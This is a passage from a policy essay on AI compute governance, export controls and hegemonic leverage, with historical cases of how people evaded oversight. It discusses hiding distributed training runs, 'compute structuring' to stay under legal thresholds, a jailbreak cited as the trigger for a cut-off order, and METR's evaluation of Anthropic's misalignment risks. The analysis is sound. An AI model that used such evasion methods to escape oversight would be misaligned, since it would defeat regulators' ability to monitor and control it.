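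*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become less visible within a decade if distributed training keeps growing. It also cites a more fundamental objection from Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take total control of the world's computing infrastructure. Mueller's claim seems too strong while the largest runs need chips that so few firms make.

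Kryś and colleagues stress that spreading out a training run also doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, so they expect export controls to stay relevant. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also from MIRI, finds that the cost of hiding a training run rises steeply with its size, so a high legal limit on run size is much easier to enforce than a low one.

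Counting chips has its own weakness because so many have already been sold. Epoch AI put the world's stock at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in December 2025. The 290,000 chips in the example are less than 2% of that, so to rule out a hidden run of that size by counting alone, an overseer would have to account for more than 98% of the world's AI chips. Smugglers have already diverted some of them.

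### Renting compute abroad

When McGuire wrote, American rules let Chinese companies rent American chips through the cloud but not own them. He knew of no Chinese company that owned and ran a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. ByteDance's project in Malaysia fits that pattern, since its partner is a local cloud company.

A Chinese developer that rents American chips still depends on them, so renting is tolerable to someone who wants to keep leverage over China. Renting is a serious gap in the controls for someone who wants to delay Chinese AI, because the developer trains its model now and keeps it after the lease ends. Defenders of controls often want both leverage and delay, but they have to choose between the two when chips are rented.

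Renting also reduces visibility. A cloud company knows its customer but may not know what the customer is computing. Kryś and colleagues say that a run divided among several cloud companies would be hard to recognise unless the companies shared information. Biden's order would have required providers to report foreign customers who used enough compute to train a very large model, but it lapsed in January 2025, well before the remote-access rules of November 2026.

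### Staying under a legal threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total, according to the European Commission's guidelines (PPC Land, 2025). The developer must then evaluate the model for dangers and notify the Commission. California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with penalties of up to $1m.

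A developer could avoid such duties by keeping a model just under the threshold, or by dividing the work so no part appears to cross it. Kryś and colleagues call the second practice *compute structuring* and say they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

European officials have closed some of the easier ways around the rules. The compute used to train a large model also counts toward any smaller model derived from it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its impact is equivalent. Keeping a model in-house may not exempt it either, according to Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

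Estimates of training compute give some idea of whether developers have arranged their work around these lines. The figures below come from Rahman, Scher and colleagues, and Epoch AI.

| Model | Developer | Estimated operations | Multiple of the EU line |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4 × 10²⁴ | 0.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI | 5 × 10²⁴ | 0.5 |
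| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50 |

If developers were trying to stay just under the European threshold, we would expect models at 80 or 90 percent of it. The three models below it are at half or less. DeepSeek was short of chips, which is enough to explain its position. OpenAI had already crossed the threshold with GPT-4, so it wasn't trying to avoid the law altogether. A Commission spokesman said there were "large numbers of models" above the threshold. However, seven models are a small sample, and most of the figures are estimates by outsiders.

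GPT-5 falls below California's training compute threshold, but OpenAI released it before the state passed its law. A strong model might also use less training compute than expected because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains, developers now gain more from the computing a model uses while it answers. Training thresholds don't count that computing, so a developer can end up below one without trying to.

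The decision rule may explain why avoidance is rare, at least among the leading developers. To stay under 10²⁵ operations, xAI would have had to give up about 98% of the compute it used for Grok 4, and its model would have been much worse. Complying requires some tests and paperwork. The calculation could be different for a smaller developer whose model would otherwise land just above the threshold, since it would lose very little by staying below it.

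The European evidence is also recent. The European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to fine a developer €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers therefore designed most of today's models before they could be fined for ignoring the rules. Even so, the Commission says most of the relevant providers had already agreed to oversight by signing its voluntary code of practice.

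### What would count against this view

The clearest evidence against this view would be a leading model trained on a large number of chips that no government knew about. No such case is public, but this supports the view only modestly, because an overseer would not hear about a successful concealment. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think governments can see one another's AI projects fairly well today, but they say this visibility depends on leading models needing many thousands of advanced chips and could change.

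Other signs would be easier to observe. If decentralised training runs keep growing four times as fast as the leading developers' runs beyond 2027, Epoch AI's doubts about them will look misplaced. A cluster of new models trained with just under 10²⁵ operations, now that fines are possible, would show that developers rearrange their work to avoid even mild oversight.

McGuire's part of the case can be tested against his prediction that Huawei will produce no more than about 2% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2027. A much higher figure would mean that leaving sets China back less than he thinks. The argument for delay would also be weaker if Huawei stayed that far behind but Chinese models still matched American ones, because the US would have lost chip sales without holding back Chinese models.

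## The view that the terms of oversight decide

Huang wants Washington to loosen its restrictions on chip sales, and McGuire wants it to keep them. A third option is for a supplier to keep its power to cut customers off but commit to limits on using it. Supporters of this approach think customers leave mainly because they can't predict when the supplier will act or how much it will demand. They therefore expect an overseer who accepts limits to keep more customers, and so more power, than one who doesn't.

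The fullest argument for this view comes from economists who study finance and trade. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model a *hegemon*, a country that controls something others need and can threaten to withhold it. Their main example is the US-centred financial system, which foreign banks use to make payments. They say information technology has similar features.

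### Where a dominant supplier's power comes from

A payment system is more useful the more banks are on it, so a single worldwide system is efficient. But its success leaves each national alternative small and less useful. The hegemon's power over a foreign bank is the difference between what the bank earns with the worldwide system and what it would earn without it. The bank will accept any demand that costs it less than that difference, whether for money, a trade concession or a political favour.

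In the model, governments first decide how freely their banks may use the worldwide system and how much to subsidise a national one. The hegemon then makes each bank a take-it-or-leave-it demand and excludes any bank that refuses. The banks do business after that.

Suppose a country's banks earn 100 a year on the worldwide system. If the hegemon excluded them after they had come to depend on that system, they would earn 60, because the national system would be too small to work well. If their government had kept them off the worldwide system from the start, the national one would have grown, and they would earn 80.

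A hegemon without limits demands the whole difference of 40 and leaves the banks with 60. It also discourages them from using the national system, because less use lowers the 60 and lets the hegemon demand more. A government that expects this bans the worldwide system, so its banks get 80 and the hegemon gets nothing. In the basic model, every country does this. Clayton and colleagues call complete separation an extreme outcome, and in their general model countries only tend in that direction.

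### Why countries insulate themselves too much

Each country that leaves the worldwide system makes it less useful to those that remain, and has no reason to consider their loss. Once enough countries have left, banks that used to earn 100 on it might earn only 85, so the next government has more reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". In the example, every country ends up with 80, although each could have had 100 if coercion had been impossible.

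The argument depends on these effects of scale. If a service is equally good however many people use it, and no country can affect prices, governments in the model do best by doing nothing, because insulation would bring losses without improving their fallback.

AI chips probably meet the condition. Developers use Nvidia's CUDA partly because so many others do, and each Chinese team that moves to Huawei's software makes that software a little more useful to the next team. The condition fits less well when a business rents an AI model and could send the same requests to a competitor's model next month.

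### What a limit on demands changes

Now suppose the hegemon binds itself to take no more than a tenth of what the banks earn on its system. The banks keep 90, which is more than the 80 they would get in isolation, so their government lets them join. The hegemon collects 10 instead of nothing.

Clayton and colleagues prove a general version of this. Both the hegemon and the other countries do better when the hegemon commits to a small enough share than when it makes no commitment. A share of zero would earn the hegemon nothing, and too large a share drives countries away. In the example, that happens above 20%.

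They read the international order built around bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization this way, arguing that rules that bind a great power can serve it by keeping other countries within its reach. They also suggest that weaker commitment to those rules in Washington and Beijing may help explain the recent surge in economic threats.

Several of their assumptions make the result neater than reality is likely to be. In the model, there is only one hegemon, so countries can't play it off against a rival. Governments foresee the coercion and can't change their policies once the hegemon has acted. The hegemon also loses nothing by excluding one small bank, which makes the threat easy to believe. By contrast, the American order of June 2026 took two models away from all customers of Anthropic, an American company, and presumably lost it a good deal of business.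 Finally, Clayton and colleagues assume that the hegemon keeps its commitment, and they leave the question of when hegemons prefer to follow rules to later research.

### Why power rises steeply near monopoly

How much a hegemon can demand depends on how much of the supply it controls, and the relationship is far from a straight line. Take buyers who divide their spending on some input among several suppliers. If a supplier with a share *s* of that spending withdraws, a standard formula in trade economics multiplies the cost of the input by

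**1 ÷ (1 − s)^(1/(σ − 1))**

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers. At σ = 3, if a supplier raises its price by 1%, its sales fall by about 3% relative to its competitors'. Clayton and colleagues use σ = 1.78 for financial services and σ = 6 for all other goods and services. The table shows the multiplier for three shares.

| Share of the supplier that withdraws | σ = 1.78 | σ = 3 | σ = 6 |
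|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 45% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

At σ = 3, a supplier with a 95% share can threaten to make the input 4.5 times as expensive, but only 1.8 times as expensive if its share falls to 70%. Losing another 25 points of share weakens the threat much less.

Clayton and colleagues apply the same formula to the range of foreign suppliers a country buys from. Their full measure of power also includes domestic alternatives, the amount the country spends on the input and returns to scale, and it is logarithmic, so it rises more slowly than the formula. In a simplified version they use for explanation, a hegemon whose share of a country's imported finance drops from 90% to 80% loses about 30% of the power it gets from finance. That is nearly four times as much power as it would lose if its share dropped from 50% to 40%.

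They estimate from 2019 data that the US and its allies often control more than 80 or 90 percent of the financial services a country imports. China gets almost all its power from manufactured goods. They argue that an alternative provider with 10 percent of the market is enough for a small or medium-sized economy to withstand much of the American coalition's pressure, and that using it needn't make the country dependent on China. They acknowledge that the elasticities behind these estimates are notoriously hard to estimate.

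Nvidia, with over 90% of data-centre GPU design, is on the steep part of the curve. At σ = 3, losing a supplier with a 90% share would roughly triple the cost of AI chips. That estimate may be too low for the first year or two, because the formula assumes the remaining suppliers can sell as much as buyers want, and other chipmakers couldn't expand that fast.

A near-monopoly therefore gives the overseer strong leverage and a lot to lose. If its threats persuade customers to pay for even a modest second source, it loses much of that leverage. Customers can get most of their protection without leaving the overseer. For example, the Pentagon plans to use four model providers, which costs far less than building its own model would.

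### What makes a promise of restraint believable

In the example, the hegemon promised to take 10. Once that promise has led the banks to depend on its system, the hegemon could demand 40 instead, so this is when it is most tempted to break the promise. A government that puts the chance of a breach at *p* expects its banks to keep 90 − 30*p* if they join. It lets them join only if that is more than 80, which means *p* must be below one third. If the hegemon had asked for 5, the government could accept a *p* of up to 43%, so an overseer that people trust less has to offer better terms.

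A promise is easier to trust when breaking it would be difficult or expensive, and a law is harder to undo than a policy. The Commerce Department relaxed its policy on chip licences for China in January 2026, and it could tighten that policy again. If Congress limited the power to cut off allies, an administration would need Congress to change the law before it could exceed those limits. But the law would very likely include a broad national security exception, which could let an administration cut off allies without going back to Congress.

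A *contract* protects the customer from the supplier but not from the supplier's government. A guarantee of several months' supply would have spared Windsurf its scramble in 2025, but it would not have helped Anthropic's customers in June 2026, because Anthropic had to obey the order regardless of what it had promised them.

*Notice periods* reduce the damage from a cut-off but not its likelihood. In the decision rule's invented example, a firm faced a 20% chance of losing $100m, which brought the expected cost of staying to $21m a year, compared with $12m for leaving. If six months' notice cut the potential loss to $40m, the expected cost of staying would fall to $9m and the firm would stay. An overseer gives up little by offering notice when it is enforcing sanctions (the American order against the International Criminal Court allows companies six months), but much more when it thinks a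 model is already dangerous.

With *independent review*, someone other than the overseer decides whether the facts justify a cut-off. The review would have to come before the cut-off or suspend it, because a customer can't go months without a service it uses every day. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic broke out in February 2026 and didn't reach an appeals ruling until September.

*Shared control* relies least on anyone's good intentions, because the overseer gives up part of its ability to act. A European operator could run a copy of an American model on its own servers. The US government could then stop the updates, and American law might still apply to the operator, but nobody in the US could switch the copy off overnight. (Anthropic says the Pentagon's copy of Claude already works this way.) This arrangement is credible, but it also means the overseer can't recall a copy that turns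 out to be dangerous. By contrast, the US kept sole control of GPS, and Europe built its own system.

### Guaranteed access for Europe

Reiners applied similar reasoning to AI in October 2026, in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington. He thinks Europeans misread the June order. He says the administration was reacting hastily to an alleged *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, and export controls were the only tool it had. If the White House wanted to coerce its allies, he argues, it could find less self-destructive ways than ordering its most profitable companies to stop serving customers.

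He nevertheless takes the fear seriously because it affects European policy. Washington wants its allies to build on American AI as a counterweight to China, but if Europe expects to be cut off, it will look elsewhere. He proposes that the US guarantee Europe's access to American AI technology. European officials asked for such a guarantee in 2026 and didn't get one.

One episode he describes suggests that even modest assurances can work. France objected to the European Union joining Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, but dropped its objection after receiving informal guarantees that members wouldn't have to copy American export controls on chips.

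On access, Reiners thinks the US wants loyalty from its allies while reserving the right to use its dominance "when convenient". That is close to the position of the hegemon without limits. It may be a reasonable bet in the short run if European customers have nowhere better to go, but the risk in the model is what they build in the meantime.

### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic has also been overseen, and in October 2026 it accepted some oversight on terms it helped to set. The company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. Its stated reason was that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors.

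Anthropic has given six METR employees workspace, equipment and access to much the same internal tools as its own risk assessors use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides which information falls into those categories.

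These terms deal with an AI developer's main risk in being watched, which is that its methods will leak. METR also has no power to stop Anthropic from doing anything. By the decision rule, then, Anthropic gives up little by accepting the access.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report.

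In November METR published two assessments that drew on much deeper access, and this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still tell readers that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

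METR could also disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When the access began, the headline of Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) said that the company would be unable to silence the evaluators. That has held for METR's conclusions, but outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind them.

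Critics doubt that this is oversight at all. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. METR also depends on the developers for access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside these companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let the evaluators use their most capable internal models.

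Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to that of examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners, while Anthropic can end its evaluators' access. Here the overseen party has to make a believable promise, and for now only the embarrassment of ending the access holds Anthropic to it. The company aims to have a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. If a law secured the evaluators' access, Anthropic could no longer revoke it.

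So the case supports the view only in part. Anthropic accepted close monitoring when it could protect its secrets and the monitor couldn't halt its work. But it had other reasons too, including a White House accord it had signed, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. The case doesn't show whether Anthropic would be as welcoming to an evaluator that could stop a training run.

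### Whether a limited power still controls anyone

If Washington guaranteed that it would never cut Europe off, it could no longer get anything from Europe by threatening to. Anyone who values that leverage will object to Reiners's proposal for this reason, and the objection holds in the model, where a hegemon receives nothing if it commits to making no demands.

However, Clayton and colleagues recommend a commitment to limit the size of the demand, which is narrower than a guarantee of access. A bank that refuses to pay the promised tenth still loses the system, so the threat still works. An unconditional guarantee concedes more than their argument requires.

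Overseers can also limit the purposes for which they use a power. The US could promise never to cut off access over tariffs or European technology rules, but keep the power to do so in cases such as smuggled chips or a model that helps people build weapons. European users would then face a cut-off only for reasons that many of them share, and the US would keep the control it can best justify.

This answers the objection in principle, but it wouldn't have helped in June 2026. If Reiners is right that the administration was worried about a jailbreak, the order wouldn't have broken a promise not to coerce allies, and Europeans would still have lost both models. Customers planning for a cut-off have to prepare for well-meant ones too. Rules of procedure might reassure them more than a list of permitted purposes would. Such rules could set who may order an emergency cut-off, how soon it lapses,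 and whether the government must first try something narrower, such as having the developer repair the safeguard.

Somebody also has to judge the purpose. A government that decides for itself what counts as national security can include a trade dispute, so this judgment again needs independent review.

Even well-drafted limits help little when the overseer wants to deny the other side a technology. The hegemon in Clayton and colleagues' basic model profits only from customers who stay. Their general model allows for a hegemon that wants to reduce some foreign activity, such as military research, and McGuire has reasons of this kind for keeping chips from China. A promise of steady supply might well keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's chips, but it would also give them the computing power he wants to deny them.

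## Did monitoring and cut-offs provoke evasion before AI?

People faced monitoring and cut-offs long before AI, and their reactions are some evidence about which of the three views is right. Economists have run controlled studies of workers and taxpayers that vary only the oversight. Governments have also restricted encryption, satellites and nuclear supplies. Those cases resemble AI chips more closely, but each happened only once, so people still argue about what caused what.

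People may evade control because it gives them a *motive* to, either resentment or fear of what the overseer will do next. They may also evade it because they have the *opportunity* to get away with it, however they feel about the overseer. An overseer who mostly faces the first problem might do better to control less, while one who faces the second should close the gaps that allow evasion.

### Students who resent control

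The best-known evidence for motive comes from *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), which reports an experiment where people played a game in pairs. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give up any number of them. The other player, the principal, received two points for each one given up. Before the agent chose, the principal could leave the choice free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. A purely selfish agent would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so a principal facing such an agent would always gain by imposing a minimum.

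Requiring agents to give a minimum number of points often didn't help the principal, who earned two points for each one given. When the minimum was 10, agents gave an average of 23 points if the principal left them free and 17.5 if the principal imposed it, so the principal earned 46 points by trusting the agent and 35 by controlling. Suppose one agent would freely give nothing and another would give 40. A minimum of 10 gets 10 points from the first, but if the second takes offence and gives only 20, the total given falls from 40 to 30. With a minimum of 20, principals no longer lost by controlling, because the extra points from selfish agents made up for those that offended agents withheld.

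Most of the agents who cut back said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. Kosfeld and Falk also tried a version in which the experimenters, rather than the principal, imposed the minimum of 10. Agents gave more in that version than when the principal had chosen the minimum, so they seem to have minded the choice more than the restriction. If that carries over to companies, a rule that covers everyone should provoke less evasion than one aimed at a particular customer.

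Later experiments found a weaker effect. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with a total of 476 people. They largely confirmed that some agents give less when controlled, but the loss was usually too small to significantly undermine the benefit of control. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) report that studies in different countries have produced conflicting results on whether this loss outweighs the benefit. They suspect that a country's institutions affect how its people react to control.

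Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also asked their subjects how motivated they would feel in imaginary workplaces. These answers did resemble those in the original study, and showed much more resentment than the same people had shown in the game. To find out why, the researchers ran the game with another 228 people who got a flat fee whatever they chose. This time the hidden costs of control significantly outweighed the benefits, so people seem to resist control more when they don't lose money by resisting. When a government or company says that a cut-off has turned it against a supplier, its later purchases are therefore better evidence than its statement.

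Another reason to be careful in applying these results to chips and models comes from the economist Bruno Frey, who argued in 1993 that monitoring damages motivation mainly in personal relationships, where the person being watched expected trust. A data centre operator probably never expected the US Commerce Department to trust it. The agents in the game also couldn't leave or cheat. They could only withhold generosity, and a company that buys chips under licence has little generosity to withhold.

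### Workers and taxpayers who can cheat

In 2002, Daniel Nagin and colleagues published a field experiment on employees who could cheat. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, it covered 768 employees of an American telemarketing company who phoned people to ask for donations. The company paid callers more if they reported more pledges, so they could gain by recording false ones. It guarded against this by phoning some donors back. For the experiment, the company secretly varied how much checking callers could see, while the researchers tracked how many pledges were really false.

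Many callers reported more false pledges when checking seemed to decrease. This suggests that they were responding to an opportunity to cheat, since false pledges would have fallen if the checks had been provoking them. But a substantial proportion of callers didn't change their behavior at all. Those who felt the company treated them unfairly were more likely to take advantage, so motive mattered too, though mainly by affecting who cheated when they had the opportunity.

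The strongest evidence that opportunity affects tax evasion comes from Denmark. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) worked with the tax authority, which thoroughly audited a random half of a sample of more than 40,000 people and did not audit the rest. The following year, the authority sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups. Some letters said an audit was certain, and others said the authority would audit half of the people in the recipient's group.

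Danes hid well under 1% of the income that an employer or bank had reported to the tax office. They hid roughly 40% of the income that only they could report, and that counts only what auditors found. The same office collected tax on both, so resentment of it can't explain much of the gap. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes low evasion in rich countries more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat.

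People whose income nobody else reports may differ from salaried workers, and some may have chosen self-employment partly because it makes income easier to hide. The letters avoid this problem because the tax authority sent them at random. People who got one declared more of the income that only they could report, as did people the authority had audited the year before. If monitoring had provoked evasion, both groups should have declared less.

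The Danish study's result supports the case for counting chips at the factory. But the study is about concealment, and taxpayers have few ways to switch to a different tax office. A country or company that depends on foreign technology can look for another supplier, so the history of technology controls is more relevant to substitution.

### Encryption and the Clipper chip

Until the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies needed a licence to export it. From 1992 it readily approved mass-market software if the keys were only 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so breaking the 128-bit keys available to customers in the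 US would have taken him 3 × 10²⁶ times as long.

The Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993, was meant to allow strong encryption while preserving the government's ability to listen. It encrypted phone calls, but two government agencies each kept half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both halves. Adoption was voluntary, but the government hoped its own purchases would make the chip a standard. It also persuaded AT&T to put Clipper in a secure telephone device that the company had planned to sell with ordinary encryption.

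Hardly anyone outside the government bought the Clipper chip. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could also keep its strong encryption while blocking the government's access. The chip attached a field to each call that let investigators find the right key, and it checked this field with a code of only 16 bits. A user could try the 65,536 possibilities until a bogus field passed, which took less than an hour. By 1996 Clipper had failed as a standard.

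The alternatives were cheap because the mathematics was public and software costs almost nothing to copy. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. The US government investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. In 1995, Eric Young and Tim Hudson in Australia released a free version of the encryption used by web browsers. It later became OpenSSL, which much of the internet still relies on. Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 656 encryption products made outside the US in December 1997, and 805 from 35 countries in June 1999. The US removed most of its limits on encryption exports in January 2000.

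American software companies argued throughout that the controls were creating their foreign competitors. The timing is consistent with that claim, and some products existed only because of the controls. For example, a German company, Brokat, sold banks an add-on that gave customers strong encryption in the weak export versions of American browsers. But the internet was growing very fast then, and foreign programmers would have written a lot of encryption software anyway. Hoffman's count also does not measure sales. Netscape and Microsoft continued to dominate the browser market even while they could export only weak versions to most foreign customers.

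That last fact suggests a different reading, which defenders of the controls prefer. Anyone who badly wanted strong encryption could get it, but most people used whatever came with their software. So for much of the decade, American intelligence agencies may have got what they wanted from ordinary traffic, even though criminals and foreign governments could easily protect themselves. Whether the controls failed depends on whose communications the government most wanted to read.

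Clipper failed because it offered users nothing over other strong encryption and imposed a burden of monitoring (m in the decision rule) that the alternatives didn't. Nvidia cites Clipper as a warning against kill switches in chips, but the comparison is loose because buyers could replace Clipper with a free program and can't replace a GPU that way.

### Satellites without American parts

In the 1990s American companies often launched satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. After two of these launches failed, in 1995 and 1996, American engineers helped to work out why, which raised fears that they had passed on knowledge useful for Chinese missiles. A congressional committee later concluded that they had. Before the committee reported, Congress passed a law in October 1998 that moved commercial satellites and their parts onto the list of controlled weapons. From March 1999, exporting them required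 a State Department licence under the *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (ITAR).

Under American export rules, if a French satellite contained even one controlled American component, its maker needed American permission to send it to China for launch, and in practice Washington stopped giving it. The French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by selling a version of its satellite as "ITAR-free". The first, Apstar 6, launched on a Chinese rocket in April 2005, six years after the rules changed. Several others followed, including one for the European operator Eutelsat in 2011. The European Space Agency also began a programme in 2004 to develop European sources for components that its members bought abroad.

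Counts of the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing vary, but most show it falling from around two thirds or more in the late 1990s to half or less in the following decade. The industry blamed ITAR, the American arms export rules. Some of the blame is surely fair, since European firms advertised freedom from American licences, and customers would have had no reason to care about that without those rules.

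Other factors may also have reduced the American share. Demand for communications satellites collapsed after the telecoms crash of 2001. A weak euro made European satellites cheaper in the currency's first few years, and European governments had supported their own manufacturers for decades. A large satellite also takes two or three years to build, so a drop in American deliveries in 1999 or 2000 would mostly reflect orders from before the rules changed. Few satellites were sold as ITAR-free, so they can account for only a little of the lost share. A better test would compare customers affected by the rules with similar customers who weren't, as economists have since done for Chinese firms and for rare earths.

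The satellites also turned out to contain American parts. In 2013 the US component maker Aeroflex agreed to pay $8m to settle charges that it had exported controlled electronics without licences, and some of these parts had ended up in the French satellites. Thales Alenia said its American suppliers had told it the parts weren't controlled, and it gave up the ITAR-free line.

The alternative took six years to reach orbit and lasted about eight more, until the US government found that it still had leverage over the supply chain. Meanwhile, Congress had decided that the rules were hurting American industry. At the end of 2012 it passed a law that let the government move most commercial satellites back to the looser Commerce Department list, which happened in 2014. The law kept the ban on launches from China. American manufacturers could then sell more easily to allies, but China, the original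 target of the controls, remained cut off.

### Nuclear supply and inspections

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they are promised access to civilian nuclear technology. Nearly every country has joined. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

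That is close to what Clayton and colleagues would recommend, with limited demands under rules that apply to every country without the bomb, and a real benefit for those who accept. But most members had no serious plan to build nuclear weapons, so their acceptance shows little about how well inspections restrain countries that do. South Korea is a harder test because in the early 1970s it was trying to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium, the material for a bomb, from used reactor fuel. The US threatened to withhold support for South Korea's civilian reactors and put its wider alliance with Seoul in question. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and cancelled the plant in January 1976.

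In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the US had supplied heavy water for it. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation with India and ended it for good in 1976. The main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules, and a 1978 American law required countries to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites if they wanted American fuel.

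India refused the inspections and carried on by itself. Its engineers finished a reactor in Rajasthan that the Canadians had left incomplete, and in 1984, ten years after the test, they brought an Indian-built power reactor into service at Madras. France agreed in 1982 to take over the fuel supply for an older American-built plant near Mumbai, so one supplier's cut-off did not leave that plant without a source of fuel.

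India chose nuclear self-reliance before the cut-off, though Indian officials have often said the cut-off forced it on the country. India had planned an independent nuclear industry since the 1950s and started building the Madras reactor in 1971, three years before Canada withdrew. The cut-off probably made self-reliance compulsory sooner and for more components.

India's nuclear power program also suffered. In the 1980s the government planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but it got less than 3,000. Indian reactors ran short of uranium in the 2000s. Supply controls arguably held back India's nuclear industry for decades, but they failed in their purpose of stopping India from building weapons, and India tested several in 1998.

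In 2008 the suppliers made an exception for India. It regained access to foreign fuel and reactors in return for opening 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection, and it kept the rest, along with its weapons, closed to inspectors. These terms were far better than the ones India had refused in 1978. By 2008 it had already built an alternative to foreign supply, so the suppliers had little left to threaten it with.

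The political scientist Nicholas Miller has argued that cases like India's make supply cut-offs look weaker than they are. Governments that depend heavily on American trade and protection expect to lose both if they seek a bomb, so most never start, and nobody counts their restraint as a success. The governments that do start are mainly those with little to lose, and American punishment usually fails to stop them. The same bias probably affects the debate about AI chips, where China's search for alternatives gets far more attention than the countries that apply for a licence.

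Force also seems to have led to concealment in Iraq, which belonged to the treaty and accepted inspections at its main research site. In 1981 Israel bombed a French-built reactor there before it had started up. Iraq then put much more money and staff into a secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors didn't discover its extent until after the 1991 Gulf War. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the attack turned a loosely organised interest in weapons into a determined programme. Others think Saddam Hussein would have wanted a bomb anyway. Opportunity mattered as much as motive, because the IAEA had been checking only the material that Iraq declared. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger agreement that gives its inspectors access to undeclared sites.

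### Four conditions compared

The table compares these cases. "Gain from staying" means what the overseen party would keep or get by accepting the overseer's terms.

| Case | Cost of the alternative | Was exit visible? | Had the overseer used the control? | Gain from staying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish income reported by others | Low | Yes, at once | Yes, routinely | No fine | Almost no evasion |
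| Danish income reported only by the earner | Low | Rarely | Yes, routinely | No fine | Much evasion |
| Clipper chip, 1993 | Very low | Partly | No | Almost none | Buyers stayed away |
| Encryption export limits | Low for experts | Partly | Yes | Convenience | Experts left, most users stayed |
| Satellites for Chinese launch, 1999 | High | Yes | Yes | None, as licences stopped | Substitute after six years, later abandoned |
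| South Korea, 1975–76 | Very high | Probably | No, only threatened | Reactors and protection | Complied |
| India after 1974 | High | Yes | Yes | Fuel, but with inspections everywhere | Own programme, at great cost |

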